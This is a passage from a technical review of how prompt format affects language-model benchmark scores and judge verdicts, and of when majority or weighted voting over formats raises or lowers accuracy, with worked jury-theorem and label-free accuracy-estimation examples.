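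They also tried leaving the question out. On BoolQ, this makes a model choose the same label every time, and that label differed between sizes of GPT-3. The smallest version they tested always chose "yes" and scored 62.2%, higher than the 58.5% it scored with the question included. The next size up always chose "no" and scored 37.8%.

A prompt format can increase or reduce this competition. If it lists the options and asks for a letter, the candidates are all single letters, so rare phrases are no longer at a disadvantage, though the model may be biased towards one letter. Many good completions compete when the prompt asks the model to complete a sentence. Switching formats can therefore change a score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. The problem mainly affects base models, since evaluators usually let instruction-tuned models write their answers.

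### Steady averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that format sensitivity may come more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models. Their results support this for average scores and, on most of the benchmarks, for rankings, but individual answers were less stable.

For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions in all 12 formats. Overall, the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format on 73% of the questions. The share was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 86% for ARC-Challenge, but only 52% for GPQA, where the model was Gemma-2.

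Some of these changes had causes other than the format. The MATH prompts also used different solved examples, and on NarrativeQA the students agreed with one another less often about what counted as correct. Neither problem affects the GPQA figure.

The averages stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and, as on ARC-Challenge, the model's answers to 14% of them change between formats. If the model had an independent 50% chance of getting each of those 140 questions right in every format, the standard deviation of its accuracy across formats would be about 0.6 points. The measured standard deviation for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points.

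A vote can affect accuracy only on these changing questions, because if the model is right in every format or wrong in every format, the vote will be too. On the GPQA sample, a vote could therefore differ in correctness from a single format on at most 48% of the questions. It would score higher than that format only if it corrected more answers than it made wrong.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of this variation comes from formats that are better or worse overall. The calculation first takes the gap between the model's best and worst format on each question and averages these gaps over all questions (the local span). It then takes the gap between the average scores of the best and worst formats (the global span). The interaction share is what the second gap leaves unexplained:

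interaction share = 1 − global span / local span

For the invented model X from the first section, the formats' average scores differ by up to 60 points, and the answer changes on four of the five questions. Its interaction share is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 25%, so most of the variation comes from format A being better than the others. For model Y, all three formats score 60%, but the answer changes on three of the five questions. Its interaction share is 100%, so choosing a different format for the whole test would not raise its score.

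In Sadrieh's experiments with four small trained models, the average share was 54%. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few formats did badly on nearly every question, and above 70% on ANLI and WiC. Picking the best format can remove only the part that is common to all questions, because the rest depends on which format suits which question.

### Judges have prompts too

A model judge also works from a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, it compared each judge's agreement across the two instructions with its agreement when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice.

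Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt gave 0.89. Across the five wordings, the models averaged 0.40, compared with 0.80 for human annotators who received the same reworded instructions. Agreement varied greatly between models. When judging whether an answer was correct, GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 and Qwen3-VL only 0.20.

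The wording of the judging prompt could also change which model appeared best. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, the average Kendall's τ between rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four models. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so close scores may explain some of the swaps. On one set of dialogues, however, the rankings never changed.

Subasic and colleagues' correctness judges rated answers from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than deciding whether an answer matches a label. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs on a classification task and found an average accuracy of 96.5%. But when a long, detailed prompt replaced the basic one, the rate of lenient verdicts fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Judges that are accurate on clear cases can still differ in how strictly they judge doubtful ones. *The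 Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two equivalent prompts on only ten questions, and the majority verdict over 20 trials changed for several of them.

This evidence weakens Hua and colleagues' conclusion only a little. They kept the judging prompt the same for all 12 formats of a benchmark, so a strict or lenient judge would tend to lower or raise all 12 scores together. A second judge gave almost the same scores on ARC-Challenge, and the main judge agreed closely with the students on every benchmark except NarrativeQA. Comparing scores from studies whose judges had different prompts is riskier.

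Combining several judging prompts can improve agreement with human ratings, depending on how the scores are combined. On three datasets, Subasic and colleagues found that averaging the scores from five prompts raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.54. Taking the most common score did worse than the original prompt on two of the three datasets, perhaps because this method treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the prompts agreed gave the highest correlations, up to 0.63, but left out the hardest cases.

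### Training format sensitivity away

Two projects from 2026 tried training models to handle more prompt formats. If format sensitivity came only from grading, this training would make no difference under a fair grader.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Training on several prompt formats usually beat training on one. For the smaller Llama model, the score in the worst format rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap between the best and worst formats remained large with every method, at 40% to 57% of performance.

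They also tried two more elaborate methods. One penalized the model when its output probabilities differed between formats of the same question, and the other pushed its internal representations of those formats closer together. Neither reliably beat mixing formats in the training data. On the Llama models, the first method made outputs more alike for familiar tasks and formats, but the advantage disappeared on new ones.

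The training updates suggest one reason. Sadrieh and Štefánik worked out separately how each of six formats of a question would change the model. On 57% to 64% of the parameters, at least two formats produced changes in opposite directions. If the directions were random, this would happen on about 97% of the parameters. The formats changed the model in largely similar ways, but they conflicted enough to weaken the changes they had in common.

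Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring method. The main score, Rouge-L, measures how closely an answer's words and their order match the label, so it penalizes a correct answer that is worded differently. When Sadrieh scored the models by the probabilities of the options instead, the gap between the best and worst formats shrank for all four models. But the outputs Sadrieh inspected by hand were in the expected form, so the models lost at least some of the points by choosing the wrong answer.

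Sadrieh also tried to resolve the conflicts directly. For each parameter, the method finds the direction with the most support across formats and ignores the updates that point the other way. On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation in each question's score across formats, but it barely changed the gap between the best and worst formats. It had no clear advantage on the two larger models, for which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In a hand-checked sample of six questions, one of the trained models gave the same answer in every format to four of them, and at least one of those answers was wrong.

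Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a fairer grader in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model solved a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. A panel of three model judges graded the fill-in-the-blank and open answers. Before multi-format training, the open model GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four.

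Training on all four formats raised the all-format figure to 19.6%. To check whether more training alone explained the gain, Liu and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size. One had only multiple-choice questions, and the other presented 30% of its questions in all four formats. The multiple-choice set raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but left the all-format figure at 12.1%. The mixed set raised the all-format figure to between 17.0% and 17.8%, depending on which questions were rewritten. String matching can't explain this difference, so part of the sensitivity must come from the model.

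However, these four formats differ in more than presentation. A model can guess the answer to a true/false question but has to produce the answer to an open one. Before training, GLM4-9B got only about a quarter of the fill-in-the-blank questions right, so it could not have solved more than that in all four formats. Training on all four formats also raised scores on BIG-bench Hard, an outside benchmark, by only about a point or less.

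GLM4-32B, a larger model, solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats before any of this training, more than the smaller model solved after it. Training on all four formats raised that share to 31.1%.

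## Theory: when voting over formats raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Even under a fair grader, some of a model's answers change with the prompt format, and voting can raise or lower accuracy only on those questions. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how correct answers are distributed across formats and questions. The mathematics was first developed for juries, long before language models existed.

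### The jury calculation

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question in five formats, and each format has a 60% chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five formats are right. There are ten ways to pick three formats out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

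The vote raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. If each format is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to 31.7%, because each format now picks the wrong answer 60% of the time.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters are right independently of one another, all with the same probability above one half, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and approaches 100%. If a coin toss settles ties, an even-sized group is exactly as accurate as the group with one fewer voter, so four such formats do as well as three.

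To apply the calculation to a whole benchmark, we must assume that each question has only two possible answers, that all formats are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that the 60% holds for every question. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook and matters most.

### From test averages to single questions

As in the *Brittlebench* analysis, an average accuracy of 60% across formats doesn't show whether the model gets the same questions right in every format. If it does, voting doesn't change its accuracy.

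To work with single questions, imagine a large pool of reasonable formats, and let q be the share of them in which the model gets a particular question right. An evaluator draws k formats at random, with k odd. Writing C(k, j) for the number of ways to pick j formats out of k, the chance that the majority is right on that question is

P_k(q) = Σ C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above k/2

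Ensemble accuracy is the average of P_k(q) over the questions, while average-format accuracy is the average of q. As k grows, P_k(q) approaches 1 where q is above one half and 0 where it is below. Voting over many formats therefore raises accuracy on questions that most formats answer correctly and lowers it on questions that most answer incorrectly.

An ensemble can score below the average accuracy of its formats. If a model gets 40% of the questions right in every format and the other 60% right in four formats out of ten, its average accuracy is 64%. A vote over many formats scores only 40%, because the right answer is in the minority on the other 60% of questions.

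With exactly three formats and two possible answers, the difference has a simple form that needs no assumption about independence. Where two formats are right, the vote scores 1 and the average scores 2/3. Where one is right, the vote scores 0 and the average 1/3. Otherwise they are equal, so

ensemble accuracy − average-format accuracy = (share of questions with two formats right − share with one right) / 3

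The invented model Y from the first section answers three of the five questions correctly under two formats and none correctly under only one, so voting raises its accuracy by 20 points. Model X answers four of the five correctly under only one format, so voting lowers its accuracy by 27 points.

Most of the published theory concerns repeated samples of a single prompt, where q is the chance that a fresh sample is right. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, notes that the theory also covers a set of prompts if each call draws its prompt afresh and all answers are converted to a shared set of labels. If the formats stay fixed throughout a test, the formula gives the average result over possible draws of formats, and a particular set may do better or worse.

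With repeated sampling, voting can raise a model's overall score while lowering its chance of a right answer on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised their overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Gains of as much as 66 or 70 points on a few questions outweighed many smaller losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same split by difficulty, with voting helping on easy questions and making no difference or doing harm on hard ones.

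### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The gains and losses from voting grow at different rates, so a test's score can change direction as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which q is 0.9 for 70% of the questions and 0.4 for the rest. The table shows the results for several numbers of votes.

| Votes | Accuracy where q = 0.9 | Accuracy where q = 0.4 | Whole test |
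|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% |
| 23 | nearly 100% | 16.4% | 74.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes, and by 23 votes the ensemble is worse than a single vote. The reason is that two extra votes can change the result only when the existing majority leads by one. The change in accuracy on a question is

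P_{k+2}(q) − P_k(q) = C(k, m) × [q(1 − q)]ᵐ × (2q − 1), where m = (k + 1)/2

The last factor determines whether accuracy rises (q above one half) or falls (q below one half). The power of q(1 − q) determines how quickly the changes shrink as votes are added. Since q(1 − q) is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, accuracy on the easy questions makes nearly all its gains in the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling as more votes are added.

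Accuracy can also fall before it rises. In another of Liu's examples, it starts at 75%, drops to 73.8% at five votes and eventually reaches 79.2%. Some mixtures of questions would make the curve change direction infinitely often, but its rises and falls together never total more than 50 percentage points.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, tested GPT-3.5 on one dataset of 500 claims, each with four possible verdicts, such as "supported" or "not enough evidence". Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56%, so more calls made that wrong verdict nearly certain to win the vote. Their definition of a call allows for different prompt wordings as well as random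 sampling.

Adding votes never lowers accuracy on yes/no questions if the questions meet a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tendency to competence. At every distance from one half, at least as many questions must have q above one half as below it. For example, there must be at least as many questions with q = 0.6 as with q = 0.4. Liu's first example breaks this condition because it has questions at 0.4 but none at 0.6. Even when the condition holds, accuracy approaches only the share of questions with q above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half.

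### More than two answers

On multiple-choice questions, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are divided. Suppose there are three options and the right one has a 40% chance in each vote. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong option, three votes give an accuracy of 35.2%, and many votes give nearly 0%. If it splits evenly between the two wrong options, three votes give 42.4%, and many votes give nearly 100%. As Liu points out, the effect of voting therefore depends on whether the wrong votes go to the same option, as well as on the accuracy of each vote.

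The size of the leading answer's lead determines how fast the vote settles. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for independently drawn voters. If there are a possible answers and the most common one leads the next by γ, then k votes select it with probability at least

1 − (a − 1) × exp(−kγ²/2)

The bound depends on γ squared, so halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee. On Chen and colleagues' hard claim, the wrong verdict led by 0.22, so 170 votes are enough for the wrong verdict to win at least 95% of the time. The bound is conservative, and far fewer votes would probably be enough.

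Different models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When one model answers the same question in several formats, the training and weights are also the same, so there is little reason to expect its errors to be more independent.

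### Shared errors

Separate prompts can't influence one another's answers, just as secret ballots keep jurors from copying each other, but this isn't enough to make the errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking, still make voters right or wrong together. For example, a misleading passage can lead a model to the wrong answer in every format.

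It also describes a dilemma for anyone defending Condorcet's theorem. Votes may be independent once their common causes are held fixed, which here means looking at one question at a time. But some questions are misleading, so it is then no longer plausible that every voter is right more than half the time. The question-level calculation above allows for this by letting q fall below one half.

The Jaccard overlap, one measure of shared errors, is the number of questions that both formats get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two formats are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions. At least one is wrong on 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, so the overlap is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. For an overlap of 0.40 at the same accuracy, both formats would have to be wrong on 22.9% of questions.

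An overlap is hard to interpret without the formats' accuracies. If two independent formats each have error rate e, their overlap is e/(2 − e), so two independent formats that are each right only 43% of the time would also have an overlap of 0.40.

Correlation ρ is another measure. If formats come at random from a pool and their average accuracy is μ, it equals the task-difficulty share of the variance in the *Brittlebench* analysis:

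ρ = variance of q across questions / [μ(1 − μ)]

Saying that questions differ in difficulty is thus another way of saying that errors are correlated. A common formula converts the correlation ρ among N votes into a number of "effective" votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this idea to panels of different judge models and estimates that nine of them are equivalent to about two independent votes.

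However, neither overlap nor correlation is enough to predict the vote's accuracy. Liu derived the highest and lowest accuracy that a majority vote of three can have for a given average accuracy and correlation. With an average accuracy of 60% and an overlap of 0.40, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29, the majority vote could score anywhere from 57.6% to 67.3%. Three independent votes would score 64.8%, so a vote with shared errors can be more or less accurate than an independent one.

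The high figure arises if the model always gets 16% of the questions wrong and has a 71% chance on each of the rest. The shared errors are then confined to that 16%, and voting raises accuracy on the other questions. The low figure arises if the model always gets 30% of the questions right and has a 43% chance on each of the rest, where voting lowers accuracy.

Liu also found a simple check, in which the model answers each question twice, with the format drawn at random each time. Three votes are certain to beat one if exactly one answer is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. The check requires labels and enough questions to estimate both frequencies well. If the condition fails, voting may still help, but the pairs alone don't guarantee it.

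### Formats of unequal accuracy

Suppose three formats have independent errors and accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The majority is right if the best format is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the best is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792

The ensemble scores 79.2%, above the average of 70% but well below the best format's 90%. The two weaker formats outvote the best one correctly on 3.6% of questions and wrongly on 14.4%. Adding two formats with the same accuracy as each other to a 90% format would improve on it only if each were right more than 75% of the time.

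Adding two more independent 60% formats lowers the score slightly, to 78.6%. Adding more would eventually bring accuracy back above 90%, but it would take more than 30 such formats, and real formats don't have independent errors. Giving better formats more weight can avoid the loss if their accuracies can be estimated.

A more varied set of formats may therefore reduce shared errors and still lower the score, if the added formats are weak. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested for this trade-off with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and its answers were combined by a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. With the usual prompt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. When all eight attempts used one of three alternative prompts, which recommended strategies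 such as working backwards, it solved 37, 39 and 36 problems respectively.

Three mixtures of these prompts with the usual one solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but each mixture ran only once, and all three scores are within the usual prompt's standard deviation of 1.7 problems. The results therefore can't establish that mixing lowers performance, though they also give no sign of a large gain.

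### Why any-format accuracy is not ability

Any-format accuracy never falls as formats are added. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability q, k independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Three coin tosses per yes/no question gave 87.5% in the first section, and ten give 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%. Ten random guesses per four-option question give 94.4%. The accuracy of a majority vote over the coin tosses stays at 50%.

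Even without randomness, if one format makes a model always answer "yes" and another makes it always answer "no", their any-format accuracy is 100%, though the model may not have used the questions at all. In the tests described above, some versions of GPT-3 showed this kind of bias, giving a single label every time when the question was left out.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k repeated samples succeeds, has the same weakness. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success, however small. The paper proposes reporting the share of tasks on which the success rate exceeds a chosen level. The equivalent for formats would be the share of questions that a model answers correctly in, for example, at least 80% of the formats.

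Any-format accuracy is useful as a ceiling on the accuracy of any rule that selects among a model's answers, since such a rule cannot be right when all the answers are wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured this ceiling for repeated samples from three models on 150 questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses in 43% of cases. A perfect selection rule could recover those cases, but it would have to recognize the right answer without the label.

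### Limits that more votes cannot remove

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proved that majority voting over repeated samples of one prompt has a constant error on some questions, however many samples it uses. In the paper's construction, several wrong answers are each more likely than the right one. If the right answer is rare enough, the error remains even when the vote weights each answer by a perfect score of its quality, because the wrong answers' higher frequency outweighs the right answer's higher score.

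They also tried another rule, which discards rare answers and lets a separately trained scoring model choose among the rest. On 500 mathematics problems, with one answer submitted for each, majority voting scored 86.4% and the new rule scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on how common an answer had to be to be kept. The gain was at most one percentage point, but the new rule can reject the most common answer when it is wrong, which an unweighted vote cannot do. On a harder set of competition problems, the accuracy of majority voting stayed low as the number of samples grew from 100 to 2,000.

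Testing with only a few votes cannot rule out such a limit. Liu proved, also for repeated calls, that accuracies at any fixed set of vote counts don't determine the accuracy that unlimited votes would approach. If the chance of a correct vote is just above one half on one question and just below it on another, a few votes give almost the same accuracy on both, but with more votes accuracy approaches 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

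In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) analyze the answers each voter actually gave without assuming that voters are independent, so their work applies directly to a fixed set of formats. They prove that adding voters can lower accuracy, and calculate how much each voter contributes on average across all possible smaller ensembles. For example, on a yes/no question that two of three formats get right, each right format contributes +0.5 and the wrong one −0.25. They applied the method to prompts for image-classification models.

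*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested votes over reworded prompts for labelling text. As the number of prompts in the vote rose from one to ten, average agreement between results reached 0.95 on one set of tasks. The paper warns that higher agreement need not mean more correct labels. Two large votes over the same pool of formats will usually agree on a question even if most of the pool gets it wrong.

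An evaluator who uses several formats can change which ones are in the pool, which changes q for each question, whereas drawing more samples from one prompt cannot change its most likely answer. If the model gets a question right in 40% of the original formats, replacing some of the worst formats may raise that share above one half. The vote would then be right, but part of the gain would come from finding better formats, which might have raised the score without any voting.

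## Methods that learn how much to trust each format

When formats differ in accuracy, an evaluator can keep the weaker ones in the ensemble but give their votes less weight. If the accuracies are known, a short formula gives the best weights. Usually they are unknown because the questions have no labels, so several methods estimate them from how often the formats agree.

### Weights for known accuracies

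Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, the formats' errors are independent, and each format is as accurate on "yes" questions as on "no" questions. The best weight for a format with accuracy p is then its log-odds:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, a "yes" from a format with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A format with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero because its votes carry no information. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

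A majority vote of three formats with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% scored 79.2% in the previous section. Their log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker formats have a combined weight of 0.81, so they cannot outvote the best one, and the weighted vote scores 90%. At least six 60% formats would have to vote together against the best format to outvote it.

With three formats, two possible answers and positive weights, a weighted vote always gives one format's answer if that format outweighs the other two together. Otherwise, it gives the same result as a plain majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for when the best voter should decide alone. For example, when two formats are each 60% accurate, a third should decide alone if its accuracy is at least 69.2%. The paper also proves that a plain majority vote is the best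 rule when all voters are equally accurate and independent.

Weighting can help more in larger groups. Ai and colleagues simulated four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. On questions with two options, majority voting scored 85.1%, the best voter alone 90.3% and the optimal weights 91.4%. For questions with K options, the optimal weight for a voter with accuracy p is ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)), provided the evaluator shuffles the options so that wrong votes are spread evenly across the letters. With ten options, the advantage of optimal weights over majority voting fell from 6.2 points to 1.3, because wrong votes rarely landed on the same option.

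### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two formats that are usually right will usually agree, while a format that guesses at random will agree with any other only about half the time. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Fast and Three-rious* to calculate the accuracies of three formats without labels.

A format's vote v and the true answer Y are each +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The product vY is therefore +1 when the format is right and −1 when it is wrong. For a format with accuracy p, the average of vY over many questions is a = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This average is 1 for a format that is always right and 0 for one that guesses at random.

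Calculating a directly would require the labels. But Y² is always 1, so for formats 1 and 2

v₁v₂ = (v₁Y)(v₂Y)

If the two formats' errors are independent, the average of this product is a₁a₂. The evaluator can measure the same average from the votes alone, because it is the share of questions on which the formats agree minus the share on which they disagree. Call it m₁₂. Three formats give three equations:

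m₁₂ = a₁a₂, m₁₃ = a₁a₃, m₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

The formulas for a₂ and a₃ have the same form.

Suppose the true accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60%, which makes the values of a 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Formats 1 and 2 will agree on 62% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The evaluator sees only these rates, which give average products of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, and calculates:

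- a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6
- a₂ = √(0.24 × 0.08 / 0.12) = 0.4
- a₃ = √(0.12 × 0.08 / 0.24) = 0.2

Since p = (1 + a)/2, these values recover the accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. With more than three formats, Fu and colleagues repeat the calculation for every set of three and take the mean or median of the results.

Values of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 also satisfy the same equations, which would mean accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40%. The evaluator can't rule this out from the votes and so has to assume that the formats are better than chance on average.

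### When the estimates are wrong

The three equations hold exactly only if each format is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" questions. Suppose half the answers are "yes", and three formats each get 90% of the "yes" questions right but only 50% of the "no" questions. Each format is 70% accurate overall, but the formats agree more often than that accuracy implies because all three lean towards "yes". The average products are 0.32 instead of 0.16, so the estimated accuracy is 78%.

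*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) avoids this error by using the covariance, which is the average product of two votes minus the product of their averages. In this example, each format's average vote is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16, which gives the correct accuracy of 70%. If one answer is more common, all the covariances shrink by the same factor, so the estimates of a are slightly too low but the formats keep their order. On BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are "yes", the estimates would be about 3% too low.

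Small tests can also make the estimates unreliable. In the example with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, the product of 0.08 would have a standard error of about 0.07 on a test of 200 questions. If chance raised the product to 0.15, the estimate for the best format would fall from 80% to 72%, and if it lowered the product to 0.01, the formula would give an accuracy above 100%.

Dependence between formats can cause larger errors. Suppose format 1 is 80% accurate, while formats 2 and 3 are each 60% accurate and differ only by a comma, so the model always gives the same answer in both. The average product is 0.12 for format 1 paired with either of the others, and 1 for formats 2 and 3 paired together. With these values, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 56% for format 1 and 100% for each of the two near-duplicates.

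Errors are also dependent when some questions are hard in every format. If a model gets the same half of the questions right in every format and guesses independently in each format on the rest, each format is 75% accurate, but the formula estimates 85%. This overestimate doesn't affect the vote, because the formats still get equal weights. The weights become misleading when only some formats share an error.

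Parisi and colleagues simulated an extreme case: 100 sources answered 600 questions, and some of them formed a "cartel" that tried to match a set of answers different from the correct one. They weighted each source according to the main pattern in the covariances between the sources' answers. With 20% of the sources in the cartel, this method still found nearly all the right answers and majority voting did much worse, but every method failed when the cartel was too large.

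If seven out of ten prompt formats make a model misread a question type in the same way, those seven will agree with one another most often. A method that weights formats only by agreement will then give them the most weight. Labels for some of the questions could reveal the mistake, but adding more unlabelled questions of the same kind could not.

### Dawid and Skene, and weak supervision

Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a model that estimates the reliability of several annotators and the true answers at the same time. As Parisi and colleagues explain, the usual procedure starts with a guess at the answers, often the majority vote. It treats that guess as correct to calculate each annotator's accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions, then uses those accuracies to weight the votes and produce new answers. It repeats both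 steps until the results stop changing.

Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on a poor solution if the initial guess is bad. Parisi and colleagues tested this with the predictions of 33 machine-learning programs on 17 datasets. Starting from their covariance-based answers worked at least as well as starting from a majority vote. The difference was clearest where many programs performed close to chance.

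Weak supervision applies the same idea to sources such as keyword rules, dictionaries and other models, which may share systematic errors more often than human annotators do. In *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018) estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree, when the user specifies which sources depend on one another. On three text-classification tasks, their method scored 6.8 points higher than majority voting on average.

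This gain probably overstates what weighting would do for prompt formats. Different formats of one question have the same set of possible answers, but the sources here did not. Some distinguished only people from organizations, while others distinguished doctors from lawyers. Some could output only one label, and handling those one-label sources correctly accounted for 2.8 of the 6.8 points. The scores also came from a separate model trained on the combined labels.

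In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) used prompts as the sources. To detect spam comments, for example, they asked a model whether the comment told the reader to do something and whether it mentioned the writer's own channel. They used Fu and colleagues' method to combine the answers, then trained a smaller model on the resulting labels. When T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, answered the prompts, the smaller model's accuracy on YouTube comments was 92.0%, compared with 58.7% when its training labels came from a single question asking whether the comment was spam.

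However, these prompts asked different questions, so much of the gain may come from the extra information in them. Results also depended on the model. On a task about whether two people were married, the method raised T0++'s score from 41.5 to 62.9 on a 100-point scale but lowered the score of InstructGPT Curie, an OpenAI model, from 49.6 to 41.0. Arora and colleagues later applied weak supervision to their prompt chains.

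### Finding dependent formats

Ratner and colleagues' method needs a list of which sources depend on one another. Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, try to infer this list from the votes. They start with the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the votes of each pair of sources move together. This table can't directly show which sources share errors, because the votes of any two reasonably accurate sources will move together when both match the true answer.

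They therefore invert the matrix, which helps separate direct connections from indirect ones. If the table included the true answer as an extra source, the inverse would have a zero for any two sources with no direct connection. The true answer isn't available, and leaving it out changes every entry. But each source has one number, and the change for any pair is the product of their two numbers.

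Varma and colleagues look for the combination of this pattern and a mostly empty table that best fits the data. Large entries in that table mark pairs that are connected by something other than the true answer. The next step can account for those connections when it estimates accuracies, so two near-duplicates no longer count as independent evidence.

The separation depends on most pairs of formats having no direct connection. If nearly all the formats share a bias, it affects the votes in much the same way as the true answer does. Varma and colleagues prove that the separation has a unique solution if there are enough sources, but their guarantee requires at least 41, even when each source depends on at most one other. Arora and colleagues used three to six prompt chains per task, though the method may still work with fewer sources than the guarantee requires.

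Accounting for the dependencies raised F1 scores by up to 4.64 points on relation-extraction and image-classification tasks, compared with assuming independence. F1 combines the share of items flagged by a classifier that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds.

### Choosing the format that agrees most with the ensemble

A simpler approach uses the ensemble only to choose one format. Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, first discard formats in which the model shows little confidence, measured by the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers. They combine the remaining formats to get a provisional answer, or pseudo-label, for each question. They then keep the format whose answers match the pseudo-labels most often, so later questions need only one prompt each.

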